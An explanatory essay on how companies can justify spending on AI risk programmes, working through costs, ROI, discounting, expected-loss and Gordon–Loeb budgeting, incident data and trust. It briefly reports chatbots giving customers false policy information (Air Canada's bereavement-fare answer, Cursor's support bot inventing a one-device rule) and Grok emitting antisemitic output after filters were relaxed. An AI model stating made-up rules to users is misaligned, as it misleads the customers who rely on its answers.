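# Justifying Investment in AI Safety and Risk Management When Its Benefits Are Intangible or Long-Term

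## What AI risk programmes cost and why their benefits are hard to count

An AI risk programme is the staff, tools, computing power, testing and procedures that a company funds to prevent or limit harm from AI. The company may be a developer, which trains AI models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, or a deployer, which uses them in its own products or operations, as airlines and banks do. The programme competes for money with hiring, marketing and new products, so its budget has to be justified. Companies usually justify an investment by comparing its cost with its return. *The Return on Investment in AI Ethics* (Bevilacqua, Berente and colleagues, 2023) found no existing method for making this comparison for spending on AI ethics, and proposed one.

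Suppose a deployer has a chatbot on its website that answers customers' questions about fares and refunds. Chatbots are among the AI tools that companies use most widely, according to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026). The head of customer service asks for $600,000 a year (all sums here are invented): $150,000 to test the chatbot before each update, $90,000 for monitoring software, and $360,000 for three people to read a sample of conversations and correct wrong answers. The finance director wants to know what the company will get for the money.

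The best-known precedent offers little support for the request. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. Its answer was that passengers could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The airline's own web page ruled out claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) puts the total at about US$570. At that price, the $600,000 would have to prevent more than a thousand such losses a year to pay for itself.

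### The costs, on and off the books

Wages, software and computing power do appear in the accounts, but seldom in one place. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, includes a survey with the consultancy McKinsey on which part of an organisation has primary responsibility for AI governance. Information security came first with 21%, followed by risk and compliance with 19%, dedicated AI governance roles with 17% (up from 14% a year earlier) and data and analytics with 13%. The salary of a person who tests chatbots may therefore come from the security budget at one company and the compliance budget at another, and a company that wants to know its total has to search for these costs across its budgets.

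The cost of a delayed launch is harder to find because it does not appear in the accounts. If the chatbot would save $50,000 a week in call-centre wages, six extra weeks of testing cost the company $300,000. But caution does not always cause delay. In the same survey, 16% of respondents said their policies on responsible AI (the survey's term for much of what a risk programme does) had slowed their time to market, while 19% said the policies had speeded it up. AI developers stand to lose more from delay. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic told prospective investors that new models drive its customers' usage and hence its revenue, and that staying at the frontier involves a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases.

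Refused business does not appear in the accounts either, because a company does not book revenue it never earned. In a statement quoted by NDTV, Anthropic said it had forgone "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, though its motive was national security as much as safety in a narrower sense. In another case, according to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful use" of its Claude models. Anthropic kept its restrictions on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration then cancelled its government deals and labelled it a supply-chain risk. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* quotes its finance chief, Krishna Rao, telling a federal court that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple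 billions of dollars". The company estimated that hundreds of millions were at risk in defence work alone. Anthropic was suing to block the label at the time, which gave it a strong reason to estimate high.

The last cost comes from reduced usefulness. A chatbot instructed to be careful will pass more customers to human staff. If it handles a million conversations a year, hands over an extra 5% of them, and each costs $4 to deal with, the company pays $200,000 more. The accounts will record that money as call-centre wages, so nobody will connect it with safety. Stanford HAI also cites recent research in which making models safer made them less accurate, and notes that no framework exists for deciding how much of one to give up for the other.

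The first-year cost is therefore $1.1 million, but the form shows only the $600,000 requested. Advocates of safety spending reasonably complain that its benefits are invisible, but much of its cost is too, and a fair calculation has to include both.

### How many companies pay, and how much

Most organisations in the AI Index survey now have a responsible-AI policy. The share without one fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. But the average organisation scored only 2.3 on the survey's four-point maturity scale, where 2 means it is still integrating responsible-AI practices into the business and 3 means all the necessary practices are in place.

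Expected spending rises with an organisation's size, but much more slowly than revenue. Among organisations with less than $1 billion in revenue, about four in five expected to invest under $5 million in responsible AI, including specialist staff, technical systems and legal services. Among those with at least $30 billion, 41% expected to spend $25 million or more, and 22% expected to spend at least $50 million. For a company with exactly $30 billion in revenue, $25 million is less than 0.1% of revenue. The $600,000 for the chatbot would be negligible for that company but a serious request at a firm with revenue of $50 million.

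Resource or budget constraints were the second most common obstacle to this work, named by 48% of respondents, after gaps in knowledge and training (59%). Only 14% named a lack of executive support, so executives seem more willing to approve the work than to fund it.

These figures probably make the average company look better than it is. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organisations, and its respondents have responsibility for or expertise in AI governance, risk management or AI investment. Such people work mostly at companies that have a programme. The survey also leaves out China. McKinsey's headline finding is that organisations investing $25 million or more in responsible AI are far more likely to get material benefits from AI, including an effect on operating earnings above 5%. This finding needs even more caution, because the organisations that spend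 that much are mostly very large and have more money and staff for everything else that makes AI profitable. Profits from AI may also fund the safety spending. McKinsey calls the spending "a key enabler" of value, but the association does not show that the spending produces the value.

### Four ways for a benefit to escape the accounts

The word "intangible" tends to cover several distinct problems, and they call for different remedies.

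Some benefits cannot be observed, because when an accident is prevented, one can only estimate how likely it was. Suppose that Air Canada had compared its chatbot's answers with its policy pages in October 2022 and corrected the one on bereavement fares. Moffatt would have received the right answer and had no reason to go to the tribunal, and whoever ran the check would have had no evidence of its benefit to show the finance department. In the survey, a quarter of respondents said that their policies had reduced the number of AI incidents, yet only 8% of organisations reported having had any incident, the same share as the year before. Some of that quarter may remember a worse year, or may be counting mishaps too small for the survey's definition. The rest must be comparing their record with accidents that they suppose would otherwise have occurred.

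Trust is different because it exists and a company can measure it, by asking customers or counting how many stay, but it has no price. In April 2025 a support bot at Cursor, a start-up that makes a coding tool, told a software developer that each subscription now covered only one device. The bot had made the rule up. PYMNTS reports that the news spread on the forums Hacker News and Reddit before the co-founder's correction reached users. Some of them presumably trusted Cursor less afterwards, but nobody knows what that loss was worth in dollars. Bevilacqua and colleagues similarly argue that corporate responsibility in general may build a good reputation, which may raise sales and help keep customers and employees, but that these effects are hard to trace back to the spending.

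A delayed benefit, by contrast, can be visible and exactly priced. A company that keeps records of its chatbot's conversations pays for storage every month, but it may not need the records until a customer sues over a conversation from years earlier. Even Moffatt's small claim took fifteen months from conversation to ruling.

Some of the benefit also goes to people outside the company. Air Canada compensated one passenger, who had kept a screenshot and persisted for more than a year. If other passengers received the same answer, paid full fare and gave up, they bore the loss, and a better chatbot would have helped them without saving the airline anything. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a company an externality. Externalities also affect competitors. In its share prospectus, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback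 from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. A developer that prevents an accident therefore also protects its rivals, without being paid for it.

Better data would make it easier to estimate the value of prevented accidents and of trust, and finance has a standard method, discounting, for valuing delayed benefits. Neither helps the passengers who gave up, because a company could know exactly how much its chatbot costs other people and still have no financial reason of its own to spend money preventing those losses.

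### Return on investment, discounting and net present value

Return on investment (ROI) is the benefit minus the cost, divided by the cost. A programme that costs $1 million and saves $1.5 million has an ROI of 50%, while a check that costs $1,000 and saves $5,000 has an ROI of 400%. Because ROI doesn't account for scale, a company that ranks its requests by ROI will fund the check first, although the programme leaves it $500,000 better off and the check only $4,000.

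The simple ratio also doesn't account for when costs and benefits occur. A dollar next year is worth less to a company than a dollar today, because the company could invest today's dollar in the meantime. Discounting reduces the value of a future benefit to reflect this difference. With a yearly discount rate r, a benefit B that arrives in t years has a present value of B / (1 + r)^t. Net present value is the sum of all discounted benefits minus the costs, with future costs discounted in the same way.

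Suppose that a programme costs $500,000 today and will spare the company a loss of $1 million in year 10.

| | Discount rate 3% | Discount rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Value today of $1 million avoided in year 10 | $744,000 | $386,000 |
| Net present value after the $500,000 cost | +$244,000 | −$114,000 |
| ROI on the discounted benefit | +49% | −23% |

The two columns differ only in the discount rate, and the programme's net value is positive only at rates below about 7.2%. Companies commonly discount at their cost of capital, which is the return that investors and lenders require of them. Bevilacqua and colleagues use 10% in their own illustration. The choice of rate matters more when the loss is further away. If the same loss were 30 years away, avoiding it would be worth $412,000 today at 3% and $57,000 at 10%.

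In their example, a company with $100 million in revenue considers a $1 million platform for managing AI risks. Under the European Union's draft AI Act of 2021, it could face a fine of up to 6% of revenue, or $6 million, in the second year. They discount this by 10% to $5.4 million, which gives an ROI of 440% on the $1 million cost. This calculation treats the largest possible fine as certain, whereas a real estimate would multiply it by the probability of being fined. It also multiplies by (1 − r) for each year, where r is the discount rate, while the standard formula divides by (1 + r). The difference is small over one year ($5.4 million against $5.45 million), but over ten years at 10% their formula reduces $1 million to $349,000 instead of $386,000. Using it for harms that distant would undervalue preventing them by about a tenth.

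Discounting adjusts only for delay. Someone must still estimate the $1 million benefit, which is the hard part when the benefit is an accident that never happened or a customer's good opinion. Money that a programme saves for outsiders does not count in the company's calculation, whatever the discount rate.

### What deployers and developers stand to lose

A deployer spends money on particular uses of AI, such as testing a chatbot on refund questions, training the staff who work with it, and writing procedures for approving the next one. Its losses also come mostly from those uses: claims from its customers, fines in the countries where it operates, and business lost to competitors. These losses can be large, but the scale on which the company uses AI limits them considerably. The deployer is responsible for its chatbot, whoever built it. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about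 the nature of its system, and this did not affect the outcome.

A developer pays to find out what a model can do before release, safeguard it against misuse, protect it from theft, and research how to control models that do not exist yet. Much of this work needs the same chips and scarce people as making models more capable. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic, in its prospectus, described its safety efforts as "resource-intensive", said that it must divide limited funds between computing power, talent and safety, and told investors that the returns on safety are unclear. The prospectus gave no dollar figure for safety spending, though the company had said earlier that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one sample week.

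A developer's mistake also reaches every user at once. In July 2025 xAI relaxed the safety filters on its chatbot Grok. Within hours, according to Stanford HAI, screenshots of antisemitic and violent output had spread across the social network X, and xAI had to remove content and temporarily suspend the chatbot's text responses. Repairs can cost far more. In its IPO filing, Anthropic told investors that it might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the filing also covers lawsuits over harm that its models cause, theft of its models by hostile states or insiders, criminals who use the models to develop weapons, and "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A developer can lose no more than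 everything it owns, so its own calculation of losses leaves out any damage beyond that amount.

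## Losses avoided: estimating what prevention is worth

The most direct argument for an AI risk programme is that it costs less than the losses it prevents. Risk managers work this out with expected loss, the probability of a harmful event multiplied by what it would cost. A company with a 20% chance this year of an AI failure costing $10 million has an expected loss of $2 million. A programme that cuts the chance to 12% reduces the expected loss to $1.2 million, so it is worth $800,000 a year before its own cost. In general, the net value of prevention is

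(p₀ − p₁) × L − C

where p₀ is the probability of the event without the programme, p₁ the probability with it, L the loss and C the programme's cost.

A memo that compares the $10 million loss with the cost of a $600,000 programme leaves out both probabilities. One that uses the $2 million expected loss still leaves out p₁, as though the programme would remove the whole risk. A high p₀ doesn't guarantee that a programme will reduce the probability by much. If a bank's staff paste client data into chatbots on their own phones, a leak may be quite likely, but software that monitors the bank's official chatbot will do little to prevent it. Some programmes reduce L instead, such as a switch that lets staff turn off a faulty chatbot within minutes, which limits the loss from a fault without making the fault less likely.

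### The 440% return with its probabilities restored

Bevilacqua and colleagues calculate a 440% return on their $1 million platform by counting the whole of a $6 million fine, or $5.4 million after discounting, as a loss avoided. This assumes that the company would certainly pay the fine without the platform (p₀ = 100%) and certainly avoid it with the platform (p₁ = 0).

They call this an oversimplified toy example. But IBM, where several of them work, has a public calculator that uses the same formula and loads the paper's example first. The instructions for IBM's *Holistic Return on AI Ethics Framework Calculator* list returns, costs and a discount factor as inputs but don't mention probability, so users have to think of multiplying the fine by its probability before entering it.

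The platform breaks even when the fall in probability, multiplied by $5.4 million, equals $1 million. That takes a fall of about 18.5 percentage points. (The paper's discounting is non-standard; the usual formula gives 18.3.)

| Chance of the fine without the platform | Chance with it | Value today of the reduction | ROI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $5.40 million | +440% |
| 50% | 20% | $1.62 million | +62% |
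| 30% | 15% | $0.81 million | −19% |
| 10% | 0% | $0.54 million | −46% |

In the last row, the platform works perfectly and still loses money because the company's expected loss was already too small. The break-even reduction also depends on the size of the fine. If a regulator would probably demand $2 million from this company instead of $6 million, it rises to 56 points. The framework also includes terms for reputation and future options, but those returns are uncertain too and need their own probabilities.

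### How much prevention to buy

The platform had a single price, but a company can usually choose how much testing to buy, and each extra round tends to find fewer faults than the one before. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) worked out how much a company should spend to protect information, such as a customer list, from attack. They noted that their model could also help with decisions about protecting other assets.

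Their model starts with the loss from a successful attack (λ), the probability that someone attempts one (t) and the probability that an attempt succeeds (v, the vulnerability). They write L for t × λ, so the expected loss before any new spending is vL. The company then spends an amount z. A breach function, S(z, v), gives the probability that an attempt succeeds after that spending. Gordon and Loeb assume that spending nothing leaves v unchanged, and that an invulnerable asset stays invulnerable. They also assume that every extra dollar lowers the probability, but by less than the dollar before, so that the risk approaches zero without reaching it. The net benefit is

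[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

which is the earlier formula with p₁ now depending on the budget. It is greatest at the point where one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

Suppose an attempt is certain to occur, has a 0.3 probability of success, and would cost $10 million if it succeeded. Suppose also that spending z million dollars lowers that probability to 0.3/(2z + 1). The net benefit, in millions of dollars, is 3 − 3/(2z + 1) − z. Its slope is 6/(2z + 1)² − 1, which is zero when 2z + 1 equals the square root of 6. The best budget is therefore about $0.72 million.

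| Spending | Probability of a breach | Expected loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 30% | $3.00 million | $0 |
| $0.25 million | 20% | $2.00 million | $0.75 million |
| $0.72 million | 12% | $1.23 million | $1.05 million |
| $1 million | 10% | $1.00 million | $1.00 million |
| $2 million | 6% | $0.60 million | $0.40 million |
| $3 million | 4% | $0.43 million | −$0.43 million |

The first $250,000 removes ten percentage points of risk, worth $1 million. Raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million removes only four more points, worth $400,000. The ROI is 300% on the $250,000 budget and about 145% at the optimal budget, so a company that chose the budget with the highest ROI would spend too little.

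The best budget here is 24% of the $3 million expected loss. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of breach function. This example belongs to the family v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how well the spending works. When β is 1, as here, the best budget never exceeds 25% of expected loss. Across both families, it never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%.

The second family, v^(αz + 1), makes it easier to see where 1/e comes from. Each extra dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, so the function equals v × e^(−kz), where k measures how effective the spending is. The best budget is then ln(kvL)/k. Divided by the expected loss, that becomes ln(y)/y, where y is kvL, which peaks at 1/e when y equals e. The best budget is smaller if the spending is less effective than that, because less of it is worth buying, and also if it is more effective, because less of it is needed.

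In this second family, the best budget for a very vulnerable asset can be zero. In one example with a potential loss of $400,000, protection pays only if the vulnerability is between roughly 10% and 70%. Above that range, a reasonable budget hardly reduces the risk. The same might be true of an AI system that almost anyone can trick. The company could also decline to launch the system, but the model doesn't include that choice.

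### Why 37% is not a general limit

The figure has become a rule of thumb. Maryland Smith (2026), the business school where Gordon and Loeb developed the model, still presents it as a practical benchmark for budgets. Gordon and Loeb left open whether it held for every breach function that met their assumptions. *Investing in Cybersecurity* credits the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov with extending it to a large array of breach functions.

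The optimal security budget can exceed the Gordon–Loeb limit of about 37% of expected loss. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, considers threats that a company can remove completely by spending some amount b. The probability of a breach after spending z is v(1 − z/b)^k, where v is the probability with no spending. When k is just above 2, the optimum can come close to 50% of expected loss, and a small change to the end of the curve makes the function satisfy all the original assumptions. Without one technical condition on the curve's smoothness, k can approach 1 and the optimum can approach 100%. With k near 1, each dollar buys almost as much safety as the last until the threat is gone, so there's little reason to stop halfway. If the expected loss is $3 million, k is 1.1 and eliminating the threat costs $2.6 million, the best budget is about $2.4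 million.

Gordon and Loeb hold the probability of an attempted attack fixed. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker with its own goals and resources. The defender's best budget can then be as large as the whole potential loss, and it can jump from no investment to full investment as the vulnerability changes. This applies when fraudsters manipulate a chatbot into paying refunds, but not when the chatbot gets the refund policy wrong on its own.

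Gordon and Loeb's 37% limit assumes that the company already has basic security staff and tools, so new spending has no set-up cost. Many AI programmes don't meet this condition, because a company starting its first AI risk programme may have to hire people and buy software before it prevents anything. If this set-up costs $500,000 in the worked example, the best total budget rises from 24% of expected loss to 41%.

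Willemson also points out that there's no reason to think either of the original families of curves matches a real threat. A finance director who rejects a request because it exceeds 37% of expected loss is relying on a curve chosen for mathematical convenience.

### What the incident data can supply

The model needs probabilities, and Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple way to find them. To estimate them for AI, a company can look at incident databases, corporate filings and surveys.

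The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Human editors review each submission, which keeps the quality up but favours prominent cases and English-language media. The OECD's monitor, which collects incidents automatically from news in many languages, counted 435 in January 2026 alone. Neither database records how many AI systems were running without incident, so neither can be used to calculate how likely an incident is. The rate could even be falling while the count rises. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, puts the growth in companies' spending on frontier AI at over 300% in 2025, while the AI Incident Database's count rose 55%. But spending is a crude measure of use, and the share of incidents that journalists report varies.

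Databases are even weaker on cost. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from an MIT tracker, which rates the severity of each one for ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial and privacy harm. The ratings don't measure losses in money. A deployer that wants to know about chatbot errors also can't use the total, because the largest group, 567 incidents, concerns malicious actors, and 314 concern failures and limitations of the AI systems themselves.

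Company filings leave out many of the risks behind AI incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It sorted the risks into only seven broad domains, yet in 42% of the incidents, the companies had not disclosed any risk in the relevant domain before or after the event.

Executives' answers to this question range from 8% to 99% across surveys. The lowest figure comes from the survey in Stanford HAI's report, and the highest from the consultancy EY (2025). IBM's annual study of data breaches (2026) and Kroll (2026), which sells advice on risk, give figures in between. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes another survey in the same range.

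| Source | Who took part | What counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Business leaders in several regions, excluding China | Harm to health, rights, property, infrastructure, communities or the environment | 8% |
| IBM | 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach | A breach targeting AI models or applications | Over 20% |
| Kroll | Organisations in a global study | A security incident involving AI, within two years | 76% |
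| Nordqvist | 3,221 executives at employers of 1,000 or more in Europe and the Gulf | An AI incident that reached the board or senior leaders, within a year | About 80% |
| EY | 975 senior executives at companies with revenue above $1 billion | Any financial loss from AI-related risks | 99% |

Different definitions probably explain much of the spread. The second most common risk in EY's survey was harm to a company's sustainability goals, which few people would call an accident. When EY asked the same executives to pick the right controls for five AI risks, they were correct only 12% of the time on average, so they may also have had trouble tracing a loss to AI. Every organisation in IBM's sample had already been breached, so IBM's figure isn't the chance that an ordinary company has an AI breach.

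EY estimates an average loss of $4.4 million per affected company, and 27% of organisations in Kroll's sample put their losses above $1 million. The average breach in IBM's data cost $4.99 million. Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, reports an average cost of $5.33 million for incidents involving AI and $4.70 million for the rest. The $630,000 difference may be a better estimate of the cost AI adds than the $5.33 million, though the two groups of companies may differ in other ways.

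A representative sample gives much lower costs. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2026) covers businesses of all sizes and cyber attacks of all kinds. It found that 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the previous year. Their median estimate of the cost of the worst one was £0, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. IBM's average is roughly a thousand times that 95th-percentile figure. Both sources can be right, since most British businesses are tiny and most attacks on them are phishing emails. But a company that multiplies the British survey's 43% by IBM's $4.99 million will get an expected loss of over $2 million, which is not a realistic estimate for the businesses in either sample.

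None of these figures measures the reduction a programme causes. The closest is Kroll's finding that 89% of organisations with very low cyber maturity had an AI incident, against 54% of those with very high maturity. Help Net Security's *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher* (2026) reports that two in five organisations in IBM's study apply access controls to their AI models and data, while 92% of those with an AI incident lacked such controls. CIO Dive reports from EY's survey that companies with defined responsible-AI principles experienced 30% fewer risks. All three comparisons link better risk management to fewer problems, and it would be surprising if access controls did nothing. But companies with good controls also tend to have better staff and more money, which would exaggerate the effect. They may also detect incidents that others miss, which would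 hide some of it. Kroll's 35-point gap is between the least and most mature organisations, and one year's programme is unlikely to move a company from one group to the other.

### When the loss is rare and very large

A 1% annual chance of losing $500 million and a 50% annual chance of losing $10 million have the same expected loss, $5 million a year. A company can learn about the second risk from experience, because within a decade it will almost certainly have had several such losses, and its accounts will show roughly what they cost. With the 1% risk, it has a 90% chance of getting through the decade without a loss, in which case an estimate of the expected loss based only on its own records would be zero.

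Even data pooled across companies can give a poor estimate of rare losses. Suppose a survey covers 100 companies, each with an independent 1% chance of the $500 million loss in a given year. There is a 37% chance that none suffers the loss, making the survey's average zero, and another 37% chance that exactly one does, giving the correct average of $5 million. Otherwise, two or more do, and the average is at least $10 million. The estimate depends almost entirely on whether a few unlucky companies happen to be in the sample. DSIT similarly says that extreme costs are rare, vary greatly and are hard to measure in a survey the size of its own.

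Small errors in the probability also matter more when the event is unlikely. For a $10 million loss, overestimating the probability by one percentage point adds $100,000 to the expected loss. That is a 2% increase if the true probability is 50%, but it doubles the expected loss if the true probability is 1%. No one could distinguish a 1% probability from a 2% one using an incident database.

Large losses from AI are still mostly hypothetical, so researchers borrow evidence from neighbouring fields. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) checks its scale of losses against documented cases, which range from small customer-service disputes to software outages costing hundreds of millions and a billion-dollar disruption of payment systems. It also maps thousands of public cyber incidents to the ways an AI agent might cause a loss, but warns that this mapping doesn't show how often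 agents will cause one.

Trout and colleagues think the worst cases are getting worse, though Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk. They contrast the invented refund policy of 2022 with the wrongful-death suits of 2025. They report that the length of tasks agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so loss records come from much weaker systems than those a company is about to deploy. And because three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, a fault in one model could hit many companies at once. The survey example assumed that losses were independent. If they happen together, surveys will show no losses in most years and a disaster in one. A company with fifty AI tools built on one model has the same problem.

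A programme may be worth funding even if it costs more than the expected loss it prevents. Suppose that $3 million a year halves the 1% risk. The expected loss falls by only $2.5 million, $500,000 less than the programme costs. But the event would bankrupt a company with $300 million in capital, and its owners might pay the extra $500,000 to halve that chance, just as people pay more for home insurance than they expect to lose on average. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model because it assumes a company that cares only about averages, which they consider unrealistic when the loss is immense. Carfora and Orlando, in *Application of the Gordon Loeb model to security investment metrics*, conclude that sound decisions require more than maximising the expected net benefit, and recommend measures that also take in the worst case. A proposal can give both the change in expected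 loss and the change in the chance of a loss that the company could not survive.

### Working without a known probability

Break-even analysis does not require an exact probability. Dividing the programme's cost by the loss gives the smallest reduction in probability that would pay for it. The chatbot programme described earlier cost $1.1 million in its first year, including delay and extra calls to human staff. To break even, it must lower the yearly chance of a $10 million loss by 11 percentage points, or of a $50 million loss by 2.2 points. Preventing a $1 million loss could never pay for the programme by itself, because the programme costs more than the loss. Managers who could not say whether a failure has a 7% or a 19% chance may still agree that the programme could not plausibly cut it by 11 points, or that it easily could.

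Using ranges shows which uncertainty matters. Suppose the managers believe that the programme would cut the chance of a loss by 3 to 15 percentage points, and that the loss would be between $5 million and $20 million. The yearly benefit is then between $150,000 and $3 million, which could be less or more than the $1.1 million cost. If the loss would be $5 million, the programme would need to cut the chance by 22 points to cover its cost, which is more than the managers think possible. If the loss would be $20 million, a cut of 5.5 points would be enough. The company should therefore find out how large the loss could be before it debates the probability further. A single estimate from the middle of each range would give a benefit of about $1.1 million, almost exactly the cost, and wouldn't show which uncertainty to reduce first.

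Testing can narrow the range for common errors because it doesn't require waiting for accidents. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers use performance tests of this kind in place of the claims history they lack. Suppose the chatbot answers 100,000 questions about refunds a year, and tests show that the programme cuts wrong answers from 2% to 0.5%, or 1,500 fewer a year. If one in fifty of those would have led to a claim costing $600, the company saves $18,000, less than 2% of the programme's cost. If the financial case depends on avoided losses, nearly all the rest must come from large failures that are too rare for the test to reveal.

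Break-even analysis is also easiest to abuse here, because anyone can make the required reduction look tiny by naming a bigger loss. If the loss is $500 million, the chatbot programme needs to reduce its probability by only 0.22 percentage points to break even. But nobody can tell a reduction of 0.22 points from one of 0.02, and at 0.02 the programme returns $100,000 on $1.1 million. A finance director can reasonably ask what sequence of events would lead a chatbot that answers questions about fares to cost the airline $500 million, and at which step three people reading a sample of its conversations would interrupt that sequence. It is hard to think of such a sequence for a chatbot that can only answer questions, and much easier for an agent that can issue refunds or change bookings across the whole airline. To help prevent the agent's losses, the reviewers may have to read its logs within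 minutes instead of weeks.

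## Trust and reputation as returns

Correct answers about refunds prevent few expensive claims, so supporters of the chatbot programme may argue that it will also lead customers to trust the company more and buy more from it. Large companies do worry about losing customers' trust. According to Mondaq's *What Corporate America Fears About AI*, 38% of S&P 500 companies cite reputational risk from AI, more than cite any other AI risk.

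For spending on AI safety to earn a return through reputation, it must make the AI system safer, and people outside the company must be able to tell. They must then trust the company more, and that trust must change what they buy, where they work or what they charge for finance. If any of these conditions isn't met, the company earns nothing from its reputation, though the spending may still prevent losses.

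Suppose the company has $50 million in revenue and keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales after direct costs. To recover the programme's $1.1 million through trust alone, it needs $2.75 million in extra sales, or 5.5% of revenue. If only a fifth of its customers learn that it tests its chatbot, those customers must buy 27.5% more. A company with $5 billion in revenue would need a 0.055% rise in sales, which is much more plausible but too small to detect in its sales figures.

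The company can also count sales it would otherwise have lost, but only once. If its expected-loss calculation already includes customers who leave after a failure, it can't count them again under reputation.

### IBM's survey of 915 executives

*The AI ethics trust engine*, published by the IBM Institute for Business Value in October 2025, offers evidence for this argument. IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 915 executives in 18 industries and 19 countries and divided their organisations into four groups by the share of AI spending that went to AI ethics, including training, tools, staff, consultants and research. Over two years, the highest group, which spent 10% or more, credited AI with about 30% more operating profit than the lowest, which spent 5% or less.

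That 30% is a relative difference. IBM averaged the percentage change in operating profit that executives attributed to AI, and a gain of 7.8%, for example, is 30% larger than a gain of 6%. IBM's chart of the results only goes up to 9%, so the gap between the groups is probably no more than about two percentage points. For a business unit with $100 million in profit, that would be about $2 million.

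The executives supplied these figures themselves, and a company's accounts don't show how much of its profit AI caused. Companies with more experience of AI may earn more from it and have had more time to build an ethics programme. The IBM Institute for Business Value considers AI maturity the most likely explanation for the link, and concedes that ethics spending accounts for only a modest part of AI's benefits. As with McKinsey's similar finding, higher profits could also lead companies to spend more on ethics, since 60% of respondents called lack of money a key obstacle.

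Another problem is that the companies are grouped by the share of their AI budget they spend on ethics, not the amount. A company that spends $1 million of a $10 million AI budget on ethics is in the top group, while one that spends $5 million of a $100 million budget is in the bottom group.

IBM sells AI governance software and consulting, and its AI Ethics Board sponsored the research. Bevilacqua and Berente, who helped devise the ROI framework behind IBM's calculator, also co-wrote the report, so its survey is not independent support for the framework.

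Of the executives surveyed, 61% said that their investments in AI ethics had increased trust, and 57% said they had strengthened the organisation's reputation. But 53% called their governing bodies for AI ethics ineffective. If they are right, some of the money probably fails at the first step, which is making systems such as chatbots safer. IBM attributes the problem to companies giving one department responsibility for work that needs several.

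### Why buyers may reward appearances

Customers often can't see a real improvement to an AI system. IBM's report describes a financial services firm that examined all 165 features of a credit-scoring model used in loan pricing and removed three because it found no causal link between them and a borrower's ability to repay. A borrower who got a fairer price as a result would have had no way of knowing.

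Investors who read company filings learn little more. The disclosure study *Whose Risks Count?* also sorted incidents into 24 narrower types of risk and found that in half of its 1,901 cases, the companies had never disclosed the relevant type. The companies reported only 33 of the incidents. When a filing had already covered the risk, the next one usually repeated the passage unchanged or revised it without adding anything about that risk. US rules require companies to disclose only what matters to investors, so these omissions may be legal, but they leave outsiders dependent on journalists.

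This ignorance can make safety unprofitable even when buyers want it. Suppose businesses would pay $500,000 for a well-tested chatbot and $300,000 for a careless one, and the testing costs the supplier $150,000. If half of suppliers test and buyers can't tell which, buyers will pay about $400,000 for either product. That leaves a supplier $250,000 for its other costs if it tests and $400,000 if it doesn't. Suppliers therefore have reason to stop testing, and once buyers expect this, the price falls to $300,000. This happens even though every buyer would have paid $200,000 more for testing that costs $150,000.

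In such a market, a $5,000 web page of ethical principles that persuades a few buyers is a better investment than the testing. In IBM's survey, 43% of organisations had adopted AI ethics principles, but only 30% had adopted impact assessments and 26% had placed people in the business to apply the principles. Companies probably write their principles first, which would explain part of the gap.

An independent certificate could restore the higher price, because a careless supplier could pass the audit only by doing the testing. A supplier that did the testing could charge $500,000 and have $350,000 left before paying the auditor. An uncertified supplier would get only $300,000, so certification would be worthwhile if the auditor charged less than $50,000. A label that suppliers award themselves wouldn't help, since careless ones would use it too.

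People who work with AI seem to see this problem. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), labels from an unbiased third party were the most popular option, and one interviewee wanted a central scheme so that companies could not invent their own. Others worried that technical measurements would overwhelm or bore end users.

Evidence that labels increase trust is mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites one study in which AI certification labels had no effect, and an older one in which labels may have failed because participants did not understand them. In research on online shops, however, assurance seals raised trust. Other work suggests that labels help only below a certain level of trustworthiness, so the most trustworthy companies would benefit least from them.

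Business customers can check more than consumers can, because they can run their own tests and ask for documents before signing a contract. The investment firm Fidelity told IBM's researchers that its review process helps it answer clients' growing demands for information about its use of AI. A supplier that loses a contract because it can't answer such questions can cite the measurable loss in its budget request, which is much stronger evidence than a general claim about trust.

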